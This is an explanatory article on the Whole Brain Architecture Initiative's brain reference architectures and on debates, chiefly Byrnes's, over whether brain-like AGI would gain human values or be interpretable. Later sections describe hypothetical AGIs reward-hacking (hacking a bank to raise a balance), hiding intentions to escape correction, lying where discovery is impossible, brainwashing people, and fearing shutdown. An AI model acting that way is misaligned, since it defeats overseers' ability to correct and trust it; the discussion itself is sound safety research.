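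These models are fairly easy to combine. Akira Taniguchi (2025), in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, explained how two modules can share a hidden variable z, such as the kind of room the robot is in. The first module receives a picture x and calculates P(z|x), the probability of each kind of room given that picture. It passes the result to the second module, which has received a spoken phrase y such as "meeting space". The second module uses the result to make its own estimate, P(z|y), and sends this back. The first module then adjusts what it has learned about how rooms look.

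This type of model can't contain loops, but the brain's wiring is full of them. Designers first sort the brain's connections into those that generate predictions and those that infer causes. They then treat some connections as running from one moment to the next, so a signal that returns to its starting point arrives at a later moment. These steps remove the loops from the model, but they also make the program depend more on how designers interpret the anatomy.

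### Judging likeness to the brain

Yamakawa expected software to drift away from the brain as developers worked on it, so he included two kinds of check. Adequacy is how well a BRA agrees with neuroscience, and fidelity is how well the software agrees with the BRA. A program must meet both to be brain-like, because it could follow its HCD exactly even if the HCD was wrong about the brain.

Reviewers judge whether a BRA is adequate before the Initiative publishes it. New anatomical entries need direct or indirect support from neuroscience, usually in at least one peer-reviewed article. For the HCD, reviewers check whether the components could together achieve the region's supposed purpose, and whether their arrangement and behaviour fit the anatomy and recorded activity of the circuits. Contradictory BRAs can both pass, since neuroscientists often have rival hypotheses that nobody can yet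 rule out. A design that passes review is therefore a plausible account of the brain, but it may still be false.

In 2021 Yamakawa listed four ways to measure fidelity:

| Measure | What evaluators compare |
|---|---|
| Structural similarity | The software's fixed structure with the BIF |
| Functional similarity | A component's behaviour during a task with the behaviour designed in the HCD |
| Activity reproducibility | A component's activity during a task with neural activity in the matching circuit |
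| Performance | The whole system's abilities with what its tasks require |

He added a fifth possibility, which is to damage part of the software on purpose and compare the result with brain injury or mental illness. If developers disabled the hippocampus module, for instance, a faithful system should have trouble forming new memories, as patients with hippocampal damage do. This would be quite a demanding test, because a system could imitate healthy behaviour without working like a brain, but it would then be less likely to fail as a person does.

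Structure and performance are the easiest of the four to measure for an entire system, but they are weak evidence that it thinks like a person. A system can have the right structure but compute something different, and it can perform well without thinking like a person. Functional similarity and activity reproducibility are more informative, though Yamakawa described better evaluations of behaviour as an important future task. None of these tests directly compares the system's goals with people's goals.

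### How much exists

As of November 2025, there was no running system that integrated brain reference architectures across the whole brain. Contributors had produced designs for a growing number of brain regions and built a few working models of single functions.

Yamakawa (2021) set four milestones on the way to AGI: a BIF for nearly the whole brain, an HCD for nearly the whole brain, integrated software that covers nearly the whole brain, and a stage in which developers test and adjust that software in a virtual environment until they find an AGI. He gave no dates and accepted that something might still be missing after all the parts appeared to work together. *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2023) set out a more specialised plan.

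Even the first milestone is only partly complete. The Initiative's guide describes WholeBIF as data for the entire brain, but *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) treats full coverage as work still to do, and argues that the literature is so large and varied that it will require automatic extraction. The same group had already started on this. The University of Tokyo's publication list, *Brain-Inspired Intelligence*, includes a 2023 database that uses dialogue prompts, like those given to a language model, to extract neural connections from papers, and another project from that year that extracts them from printed circuit diagrams. The researchers also worked on evaluating how credible the extracted information is. This matters because designers use the anatomy to reject hypotheses, and a connection that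 a language model invented could lead them to reject the right one.

For the second milestone, the Initiative opened BRAES (2023) in February 2023, a website where contributors submit BRAs for review and anyone can download the accepted ones under a licence that allows reuse. The Initiative's first international workshop attracted more than 100 participants, according to the International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop (2024), and the organisers of the second used that event to collect more data.

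The designs so far cover different parts of the brain. The earliest HCD, from work that began in 2018, identified the part of the entorhinal cortex that tracks an animal's position from its own movements. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NM24VestibuloOcularReflex* describes the brainstem circuits that keep the eyes steady when the head turns. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of YM24Amygdala* breaks the circuitry of the amygdala down into recurring patterns. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of YS24LongitudinallySegmentedDistalCA1andPeriphery* divides the hippocampal formation along its length, across its width and by layer to define uniform circuits.

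There are at least two designs for the basic circuitry of the neocortex. Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues interpreted this circuitry as a device for inferring the state of the world in *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, and as a device for making decisions in a companion dataset, *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsDecisionMaking*. Building a complete cortex would require merging the two designs.

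One of the newest designs shows how much judgement goes into a BRA. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of TM25CILsSpiralingHypothesis*, published by Miyamoto, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa in November 2025, describes how the basal ganglia might turn deliberate actions into habits. It adopts the hypothesis that control passes from one part of the striatum to the next through dopamine cells, in a kind of spiral. The idea comes from anatomical work on primates in 2000. A 2022 study in mice confirmed direct links between individual cells that fit the hypothesis, but did not demonstrate the large-scale flow of information. Miyamoto and colleagues used these direct links as their evidence for the map.

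They then simplified the HCD by merging two types of dopamine-sensitive pathway into one and combining three output structures into a single component. They also left out the loop associated with reward and emotion, although it is in their BIF, to concentrate on how deliberate control gives way to habit. That is sensible for a model of habits, but anyone who wanted this region to support human-like motivation would have to put the loop back.

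Fewer designs have become software. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (Akira Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa, 2021) presents a model of how the hippocampus and its neighbours locate an animal and recognise kinds of places. A team under Takeshi Nakashima implemented a version in 2024 by combining a learned model of the environment with a standard robot mapping technique. Taniguchi reports that it located itself better than conventional models. It also recovered from the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which a robot has to work out where it is after someone moves it without its knowledge. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (Akira Taniguchi, Muro and colleagues, 2022) uses a BRA to design a model that finds sounds and words in continuous speech.

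The first steps toward joining regions came in 2025. At the February workshop, Taniguchi and colleagues presented a BRA that combines the hippocampus with the amygdala, so that a robot might one day take something like fear into account when it chooses a route. By that November, its computational model had not yet been built. Taniguchi's slides also show a 2019 prototype of a whole-brain model that combines modules for perception, language and reinforcement learning. This prototype is the closest thing to an integrated system, but its developers based it on a rough idea of what large brain regions do. Taniguchi listed connecting it to BRA-driven development as a next step.

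A related project is at a similar stage. In *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture*, Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues reported that they had tested the individual parts of their design, which centres on rules for action modelled on the prefrontal cortex. They expected to be able to integrate all the parts but had not yet done so.

Taniguchi also proposed updating the existing modules with transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, and asked how such models could be matched to a BRA. Transformers would probably make the modules more capable. The system's resemblance to the brain would also depend more on how the modules are connected and less on how each one works.

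## Whether a brain-like design brings human-like values

In 2017 Yamakawa said that building an AI to resemble the brain would make it easier to give it the same sense of values as people. The most detailed argument against this is in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI is possible and may well arrive, but he argues in his January 2026 revision that its builders could give it almost any values and that it won't have human ones by default.

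### Learned and innate parts of the brain

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its signals are useless to the animal at first and become useful only with experience. The hippocampus is a clear example, since nobody can recall a memory before forming one. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum and the amygdala also learn from scratch, and that such parts, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, make up more than 90% of the brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and contains the animal's inherited drives and reflexes. He calls it the Steering Subsystem because it sends the rewards and other signals that guide learning elsewhere.

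A part of the brain that learns from scratch still inherits its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. These don't determine what the animal will care about. Squirrels and people have vaguely similar learning machinery in the cortex. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) uses a deliberately simplified example to suggest that they turn out differently because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards high social status.

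Byrnes also explains why inherited drives need their own circuits. Mice run from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, which is often a diving bird. Genes could not wire this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cells that will represent such a shape there are not fixed in advance. Mice instead have a bird detector in the brainstem, connected directly to a circuit for running away.

The evidence for this division is suggestive but incomplete. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret, and researchers have disagreed for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Older babies have had more time to learn, with about four million waking seconds by the age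 of three months.

Genetic surveys of brain cells provide a different kind of evidence. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review that adopts the same two-part division, draws on recent atlases of the mouse brain. The atlases show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex repeats much the same types throughout. One would expect this pattern if genes specify drives individually and leave the cortex to learn, but it doesn't prove that the cortex starts out useless.

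Many evolutionary psychologists would disagree with Byrnes. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as likely opponents, because they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. If they are right, an exact copy of a human cortex might bring some human values. A BRA probably would not, because inborn knowledge in the cortex would presumably depend on finer wiring details than a BRA records. So the Initiative needs some other source of human values whichever side is right about the cortex.

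### A reward function that developers can choose

According to Byrnes, all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the brain's reward function, which is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, which its programmers could write however they liked.

A small calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a brain-like AI has just told its user an unwelcome truth. It values its situation before speaking at 0.5 and its situation afterwards at 0.6. With γ set to 0.9, the TD error is

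δ = r + 0.9 V(next) − V(now) = r + 0.54 − 0.5

A developer who wants frankness gives a reward of +1, so the error δ is 1.04 and the AI becomes more likely to report bad news next time. A developer who wants contented customers gives −1 because the user was annoyed. The error is then −0.96, and the AI becomes less likely to report bad news.

The two AIs have the same circuits and learning rule but learn opposite preferences. They could even share one BIF and one HCD, since the developer chooses r in Yamakawa's diagram of the basal ganglia. A test of structural similarity to the brain would not distinguish between them.

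Byrnes divides the possible contents of the reward function into three groups:

| Kind of drive | Examples | Does Byrnes expect it in brain-like AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and speech | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, sense of fairness, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if researchers work out how they operate and persuade developers to include them |
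| Drives unlike any animal's | Raising a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, by default |

His forecast depends on developers' incentives. Nobody yet knows how the brain produces sympathy, and a developer who only wants a capable system doesn't need to find out. A reward for raising a bank balance is easy to write and would work until the system was competent enough to find strategies its owners hadn't considered, such as borrowing money or hacking the bank's website.

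Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths to show that intelligence doesn't require the usual social drives. He has known a couple well, and says they understood science, language and themselves and could carry out elaborate plans. They could answer questions about honour and justice correctly but were not motivated by either. This is a serious problem for inferring human-like values from human-like thinking, because sociopaths have human brains and most of a human upbringing. It is weaker evidence that a mind could develop with no social drives at all, because Byrnes accepts that the people he knew had some, since they were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

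He gives a more technical reason in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. If every reward were zero, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan in games, would act at random forever and would not start to pursue justice. Learning can make a system much better at achieving its goals, but something else has to give it those goals in the first place.

### Controlled AGI and AGI with social instincts

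Byrnes sees two broad ways to write the reward function safely. Developers of a "controlled AGI" would decide what the system should want to do, such as design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and look for rewards that produce that motive. Developers of a "social-instinct AGI" would work out the circuits behind human moral and social feelings and install an edited version of them. These developers might not know the AGI's particular goals, so their confidence would come from understanding the process that produced those goals.

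Yamakawa's hope for an AI with the same values as people is closer to social-instinct AGI. In 2014, Ichisugi proposed a robot that feels pleasure when it does its assigned task well, which is closer to controlled AGI.

The controlled route is difficult because rewards have to refer to things the system has learned. A programmer might want to reward "doing what my supervisor wants", but that concept will be somewhere in a huge body of learned data with no labels. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes is much more pessimistic about this route than about starting from human instincts.

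Resemblance to the brain could help with the social-instinct route. If human sympathy works by sending certain signals to the cortex and striatum, a system with similar parts could receive those signals too. Engineers might find it much harder to add the same drive to a system organised differently. This is probably the best version of Yamakawa's claim. On this version, a brain-like architecture makes it possible to install human values, but someone still has to discover the right signals and add them.

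Even then, developers could cite decent people as evidence that the AGI would be decent only if it fell within the normal human range in every respect. Byrnes is sure that it won't, because researchers will probably reproduce the instincts imperfectly and the AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. To make their case, developers would need to understand in detail how instincts and experience combine to form moral feelings, and then work out what to expect from a mind with somewhat different instincts and a very different life.

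Byrnes most wants to understand two instincts, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think the friend is suffering. Approval Reward applies when the friend is thinking about that person, and it develops into a wish to be liked and respected. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful AGI, which might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip because that produces the most pleasure. Approval works against this by leading people to take pride in being honest and in respecting what others want. He finds their combined effect hard to predict, even roughly.

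### The case that drives and thinking belong together

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, come much closer to the Initiative's position. They consider reasoning from human behaviour appropriate and crucial for neuromorphic AGI, although it is usually a mistake when thinking about AI. In reply to the charge that neuromorphic AGI is unusually dangerous, they argue that nobody can fully verify how any AGI will act in an unpredictable world, but researchers can at least compare a brain-like one with people.

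They dispute the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They argue that a mind needs some basic drives before it has concepts or language, and that these drives affect everything it learns afterwards. Drives that promote social interaction may be essential for developing human-like cognition. If so, a developer could not build the intelligence first and choose its goals freely later.

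The disagreement with Byrnes is smaller than it appears. One of the paper's four authors, Randall O'Reilly, agrees with him that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes, in turn, thinks an AGI needs drives such as curiosity, and possibly attention to human faces and speech. The disagreement is over how much social motivation intelligence requires. An AGI could have a drive to pay attention to people without having one to care about them. Byrnes also suspects that an AGI may need the drives he lists only early in its training, when it knows nothing. If developers can later weaken them without harming its abilities, the early need for them doesn't guarantee lasting good will.

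Besides resemblance to the brain, Jilk and colleagues propose built-in social drives, such as caregiving, affiliation and cooperation, and rewards that are subject to satiation, as hunger is. Suppose an AI earns 1 point for its first paperclip and half as much for each one after that. Its total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never reaches 2, so after the first few paperclips it would gain almost nothing by turning the rest of the world into more. With a fixed reward of 1 point each, a million paperclips would earn a million points. Satiation removes one reason for extreme behaviour, though an AI might still go to great lengths to stop anyone from taking away its first few paperclips.

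Their other proposal is that the AGI spend its early life among varied and kind people and learn from their moral example. Jilk defended a stronger version in a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*. He argues that no formula for reward could capture human interests, and that developers should build an AGI with a brain-like design throughout, not only in its perception, and raise it much like a child.

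Byrnes agrees that upbringing matters but thinks it can't replace the right instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and the animals have sometimes caused horrible injuries. He notes that Jilk and colleagues don't rely on upbringing alone, since they would install human social instincts first, and he finds their paper largely consistent with his own views. Neither he nor Jilk and colleagues expect a brain-like layout to produce good values without deliberate work on drives.

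Raising an AGI like a child would also be slow. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times faster than a person and gain twenty years of experience in about a week. But 5,000 hours of real-time conversation with people, if its education included them, would alone take about thirty weeks. A company that skipped them would have a large head start. Several copies could talk to different people and pool what they learned, or the AGI could learn mostly from sped-up videos of people. Byrnes doesn't know whether either would be enough.

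What a brain-like AGI learns in a childhood may not last, because it would keep learning after its release. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares it to a young adult who moves to a distant city and finds that different habits suit them better. He expects its long-term behaviour to depend mainly on its reward function and its environment. An early influence could still be decisive if the AGI did something irreversible, or rewrote its own code, before that influence wore off.

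### A map of the steering circuits

If human-like values depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem, researchers need to know much more about what these regions contain. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a five-year American project to map the whole brain, including these regions, in small mammals with contrasting social instincts. It would cost $150 million, or $30 million a year, through the National Science Foundation.

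The project would map five complete brains cell by cell. Two would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. Researchers could compare the maps to look for circuits that differ along with social behaviour. Marblestone and Payne think that new microscopes and image-processing software could soon cut the price of one map from about $1 billion to nearer $30 million.

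They argue that AI developers currently have little to guide them when they design rewards. Training a language model on people's approving and disapproving ratings changes its outward behaviour, but in their view it seems to leave any hidden goals unchanged, just as a sociopath can pretend to be cooperative. A map of the brain circuits that make mammals mostly cooperative would give developers a working design to study.

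A wiring diagram alone won't explain how those circuits produce anything like human values. In an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Marblestone illustrates what is missing by imagining that he embarrasses himself in front of a scientist he admires. He feels ashamed, and on Byrnes's theory the shame comes largely from the innate part of the brain, which has no representation of scientists or professional respect. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits he calls Thought Assessors, probably located mostly in and around the striatum, link such concepts to innate reactions. Each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction from whatever the cortex is currently representing. After enough experience, the thought of a disappointed colleague can trigger one of these reactions.

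Animal research supports parts of this theory. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron that send different teaching signals to different parts of their learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine cells respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Teams at Harvard and Caltech have found circuits for loneliness and mating in the mouse hypothalamus. Marblestone accepts that the details of the theory are still far from proven, and that testing it would probably require very large brain-mapping projects.

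### How far the Initiative has specified human drives

The whole brain architecture approach has one advantage here over plans to copy only the cortex, because the Initiative set out to model the entire brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. Jeff Hawkins, who led the development of Hierarchical Temporal Memory, has argued that cortex-only AI would be safe because the neocortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that an AGI would not be a cortex alone, since any AGI will need something to motivate it.

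The initiative's published designs mostly cover the parts of the brain that Byrnes thinks learn from scratch. Yamauchi and colleagues' design, for example, covers neocortical circuits. At least one design covers the brainstem, but only for an eye reflex. It's unclear whether anyone has prepared a full brain reference architecture (BRA) for the hypothalamus.

The amygdala is not an exception, even though people commonly associate it with emotion. The dataset by Maruyama and colleagues is limited to fear conditioning, in which an animal learns to fear something that has come before a shock or other harm. *Brain Reference Architecture Integration of Hippocampal Formation and Amygdala* (Taniguchi, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same kind of learning in a design for robot navigation. In both cases, the amygdala learns what to fear, but something else has to make the shock unpleasant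 in the first place. On Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus and brainstem do this. An amygdala module could learn equally well to fear harming people or to fear being switched off.

A BRA that covered all three regions would therefore answer part of Byrnes's objection, because it would give developers a human-like reward function to use instead of an invented one. The BRA format is also quite well suited to this, because it can describe individual cell types, and experiments on rodents have linked particular cell groups to thirst, itch, nausea and the experience of isolation. Designers would have better evidence for what these circuits do than for what much of the cortex does.

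The amount of work would be very large, however. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes the innate regions as hundreds of small circuits, each with its own cell types and function. Swallowing alone involves dozens of muscles, which the circuit has to coordinate with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. A designer can reuse one account of cortical circuitry many times, but would have to work out most of the hypothalamus piece by piece. Developers could leave out the swallowing circuit, but they can't safely leave out parts of the circuitry for sympathy unless they know which parts matter.

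The Initiative's data for these regions comes mainly from rodents, so the map may not describe human drives. Marblestone and Payne chose their animals because related species have different social instincts, so a system with an accurate rodent hypothalamus might be motivated like a rodent. Human brains are much harder to study at this level, and Byrnes thinks a realistic hope may be to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

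Finally, a complete BRA would be a specification, and developers would not have to follow it. Someone could download the designs for the cortex and striatum, leave out the hypothalamus, and reward the system for making money. The Initiative's reviewers cannot control which parts people use.

### Human malice and mental illness

Even if developers copied human drives accurately, the resulting AGI might not be safe, because people with those drives have committed murder and genocide. Arakawa (2019) acknowledged this problem in *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, where a slide titled "Side-effects of Mimicking Humans" lists mental illness as well as human badness.

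His answer to badness was that researchers could simulate people to understand and control it. The same answer applies to mental disorders, and simulation might also lead to cures for them. He also suggested that simulated humans might help explain machine-learning systems that are hard to understand.

The answer has some merit, because a researcher can change one drive in a simulation, run it again and see what happens, which nobody could do to a person. Byrnes also thinks that human social instincts are at least partly modular, and that developers could turn down schadenfreude, the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering, while preserving or even strengthening compassion. He expects side effects, which developers might be able to work around, and warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

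His theory also suggests why the separation is difficult. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes schadenfreude as Sympathy Reward with its sign reversed. If another person's happiness rises by 2 units, the brain's reward is +2 when that person is a friend and −2 when they are an enemy. The same mechanism would then produce both kindness and cruelty, depending on how the brain classifies the other person. Developers might delete the negative case so that the AGI never enjoyed anyone's pain. But much human cruelty requires only indifference, so they would also have to make sure the AGI didn't put people in a neutral category and ignore them, as most people ignore bacteria.

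Researchers would also have to run the simulation before they knew how to control the result. A simple model might never show the malice that appears when a person gains great power, but a simulation capable of showing it could itself be dangerous. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* makes a related point about AI development in general. Researchers now train an agent, observe it, switch it off if it misbehaves and try again with different rewards. This stops working once an agent is good enough at planning to expect the correction and hide its intentions. If a simulated person can suffer, as Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could, experiments on simulated mental illness would also be cruel.

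Mental illness is probably harder to prevent by design than a single bad drive. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reports that genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is concentrated in cells of the cortex and striatum, while most drugs for these illnesses act on signals such as dopamine and serotonin, which come from the innate regions. This suggests that these illnesses often arise from the interaction between learning and drives. A developer could build every module correctly and still get a disturbed system if the modules were badly adjusted to one another.

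Yamakawa's idea of testing software by damaging it is awkward for the safety argument, because passing the test would show that a system closely resembles the brain but also that it can go wrong in the ways people do.

### Human drives in an inhuman situation

A drive that works well in one setting can work badly in another. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites this as an inherited drive that a warming climate has made harmful, because the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. People have similar trouble with sugar and social media. An AGI with human drives would operate in conditions much further from those in which the drives evolved.

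A brain-like AGI might have no body, or one unlike a human's. Byrnes doesn't think general intelligence requires a whole human body, citing the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who was quadriplegic all his life. But the body may matter more for values than for intelligence. Byrnes thinks people recognise their own kind partly through innate responses to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch, and that sympathy builds on these. An AGI in a data centre might receive none of those signals in their usual form. It could then fail to sympathise with people, or sympathise with teddy bears and spend resources on their welfare.

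A brain-like AGI's speed and intelligence would change its position relative to people. Much human decency has developed among people of roughly equal power who can catch and shame one another. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he often stops because he imagines being found out. A much more intelligent AGI could make plans in which discovery was practically impossible, so it might never imagine being caught. It could also brainwash people into admiring it if it wanted their admiration.

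Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on how serious this is. One reason for optimism is that people care about their self-image even when nobody is watching. Some are guided by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can brainwash an imaginary judge into approving. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, as someone who held great power for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. But human pride may need occasional contact with people who can object. If it does, developers would have to find out why and try to remove that requirement from the AGI.

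Copying AGIs adds a problem that no human society has faced. A person who wants approval has to get it from other people, whose interests differ from their own. An AGI could surround itself with thousands of copies that shared its opinions and approved of whatever it did. Developers could also copy an AGI and change its instincts, which parents can't do with their children. Byrnes expects competition to push developers toward selfish, ruthless versions over generous ones.

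## Whether a brain-like design is easier to understand and predict

The premise that people can understand a brain-like AGI covers three abilities: interpreting its internal workings, talking with it and grasping its reasons, and predicting what it will do. Yamakawa, the Initiative's chair, told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that people would find a brain-like AI comparatively easy to communicate with, and in 2024 he claimed that researchers could interpret its computation. In his main statements, he doesn't claim that people could predict its behaviour, but the safety argument needs some version of that claim, because people who can't foresee anything about a system's behaviour have little basis for deciding whether to switch it on.

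### Brain-based interpretability

In his 2024 essay, Yamakawa expected that researchers could interpret the cognitive states of a human-brain-like AGI, including pain and empathy, by matching its computation to activity in the human brain and nervous system. He called this property "brain-based interpretability". He wanted it mainly so that such an AGI could act as a go-between for people and other AI systems, but he noted that it would also help with alignment.

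Suppose neuroscientists find a circuit that is active when people feel for someone who is hurt. Designers include the circuit in a BRA, and developers build a component to match. If that component becomes active when the AI sees an injured child, a researcher might conclude that the AI is in a state like human empathy. The researcher would be assuming that the neuroscientists are right about the circuit, that the designers gave the component the right function, and that the component still performs that function after training. If each assumption independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

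When Yamakawa wrote about AI and pain, he put "feel" in quotation marks and explained that he meant a cognitive reaction to circumstances. A match with the brain could be evidence of such a reaction, but even a correct reading would not settle whether the AI has any experience. It also would not show what the AI will do for the child, because that depends on the AI's drives.

### What a labelled module leaves unexplained

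In Yamakawa's example of an HCD, one component calculates the values of possible actions. Suppose an engineer opens this component in a household robot that has just heard a child cry, and finds 0.9 for action 17 and 0.2 for action 42. The engineer knows from the diagram that these are action values, so the robot will probably choose action 17. But the diagram doesn't show whether action 17 is comforting the child or leaving the room, because the robot learned what each action number stands for after the designers had finished.

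The engineer could find out by putting the robot in many situations and recording what it does. This is useful, but it covers only the situations that someone thought to test, and an AGI is supposed to handle ones that nobody foresaw. To go further, the engineer would have to decode the long list of numbers that represents each situation in the neocortex module. The module learned this code itself, and nobody labelled what the numbers mean.

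A component's label may also misdescribe the brain, since the Initiative accepts that several HCDs can fit the same anatomy. One HCD might describe a circuit as predicting harm, and another as noticing anything important. An engineer can repair the software using whichever diagram the developers followed, but a researcher who wants to know whether the AI is afraid needs to know which diagram is true of people. The same activity could indicate fear under the first diagram but only alertness under the second.

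In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes raises four problems with understanding a brain-like AGI. Some of what it learns may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if careful study can explain one entry in its model of the world, millions more would remain. The AGI keeps learning, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to check what had changed. A company that paused its AGI could also lose to a less careful competitor that kept its AGI running.

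Byrnes has called interpretability extraordinarily hard, if not impossible, for another researcher's brain-inspired design, but he expects it to be even harder in other approaches. He therefore partly agrees with the Initiative. But he considers the comparison with language models a "red herring", because developers of brain-like AGI would have to solve all four problems even if language models were harder to interpret. He supports interpretability research as one part of a safety plan but objects to relying on it alone.

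Byrnes's series also compares reading an AGI's thoughts to judging how Magnus Carlsen is doing in a chess game from a dump of his brain's connections taken during play. One reader replied that Carlsen's own innate circuits don't understand chess either. Learned circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, send them simpler signals about whether a thought is promising or alarming. Developers could train similar circuits to report things that people understand.

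This reply fits Yamakawa's examples quite well. A circuit that learns to predict pain gets its meaning from a fixed pain signal that the developers installed, so an engineer could read the circuit without decoding the neocortex module. The reading would show that a plan had triggered a prediction of pain, but the engineer would still have to work out what the plan was. Engineers could not read empathy this way until someone identified the signal behind it.

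### How much of the brain neuroscientists can read

Matching an AI to the brain is most informative where neuroscientists already understand the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), evaluates seven ways neuroscience might make AI safer. The review is favorable to the general idea and suggests that engineers could build systems with "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". But much of the evidence it collects shows how little of the brain anyone can interpret.

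The primary visual cortex, or V1, is among the best-understood parts of the brain. Neuroscientists have studied it for more than seventy years, yet Olshausen and Field famously estimated that they still didn't know what 85% of it was doing. One recent response is to build "digital twins", neural networks that learn to predict how recorded neurons will respond to an image. Mineault and colleagues fitted curves to the results of ten such studies and estimated how much recording it would take to predict 80% of the explainable variation in a neuron's responses:

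| Visual area | Estimated recording time |
|---|---|
| V1 in macaque monkeys | 3 hours |
| V1 in mice | 8 hours |
| V4, a later visual area, in macaques | 26 hours |

These figures are encouraging, but they are a best case because the researchers mostly tested their models on the same kind of natural images they had trained them on. A digital twin can predict a neuron's activity without explaining it, since the twin is another neural network that someone has to interpret.

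Brain regions further from the senses and muscles are harder to understand. Mineault and colleagues also describe the reward circuits for social instincts, affection and parental care as poorly understood, whereas those for food are relatively well known. Empathy, one of Yamakawa's two examples, probably depends on the poorly understood circuits, so neuroscientists can currently offer little help to someone inspecting it in an AI.

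Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. When Mineault and colleagues wrote, researchers could record nearly every neuron at once only in a worm and in zebrafish, and the most they had recorded at once in mice was about a million. An AI researcher can measure every unit in a network without noise, repeat the same input, and change any value to see the effect. A brain-like AGI would be software, so its developers would have the same access. In many cases they might learn more by studying the program directly than by comparing it with a brain.

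The brain's organisation may still be worth copying. Neurons with similar responses often sit close together, and brains seem to represent things in a less tangled way than artificial networks do. Estimates of the share of a language model's units that respond to only one concept range from 0% to 35%. Mineault and colleagues recommend building models that are modular, sparse (with few parts active or connected at a time) and laid out in space, to make them easier to interpret. This supports the Initiative's preference for modules, but engineers can build modules without copying the brain's wiring. Neurons that respond to mixtures of things are also common in brains.

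A later paper, *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025), takes up the idea by proposing that AI borrow the brain's use of actions, reusable parts and memories of particular events. It attributes current systems' lack of interpretability partly to neglect of neuroscience. The paper is a research proposal, so it can't show that a system built this way would be easier to understand.

### Scores of similarity to the brain

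Using knowledge of the brain to interpret an AI requires evidence that the AI computes things as the brain does. The Initiative's test of activity reproducibility, which compares a component with the matching brain circuit, is meant to provide some of this evidence. Neuroscientists have run similar comparisons on ordinary AI models for years, and their results show that such evidence is hard to interpret.

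To compare a model with the brain, researchers usually show people and the model the same pictures or videos. In linear predictivity, they look for a weighted sum of the model's internal values that predicts activity in a brain region. In representational similarity analysis, they check whether the model and the region treat the same items as alike. If both respond similarly to a dog and a cat but differently to a car, the score is high, even if one recognises animals by shape and the other by fur.

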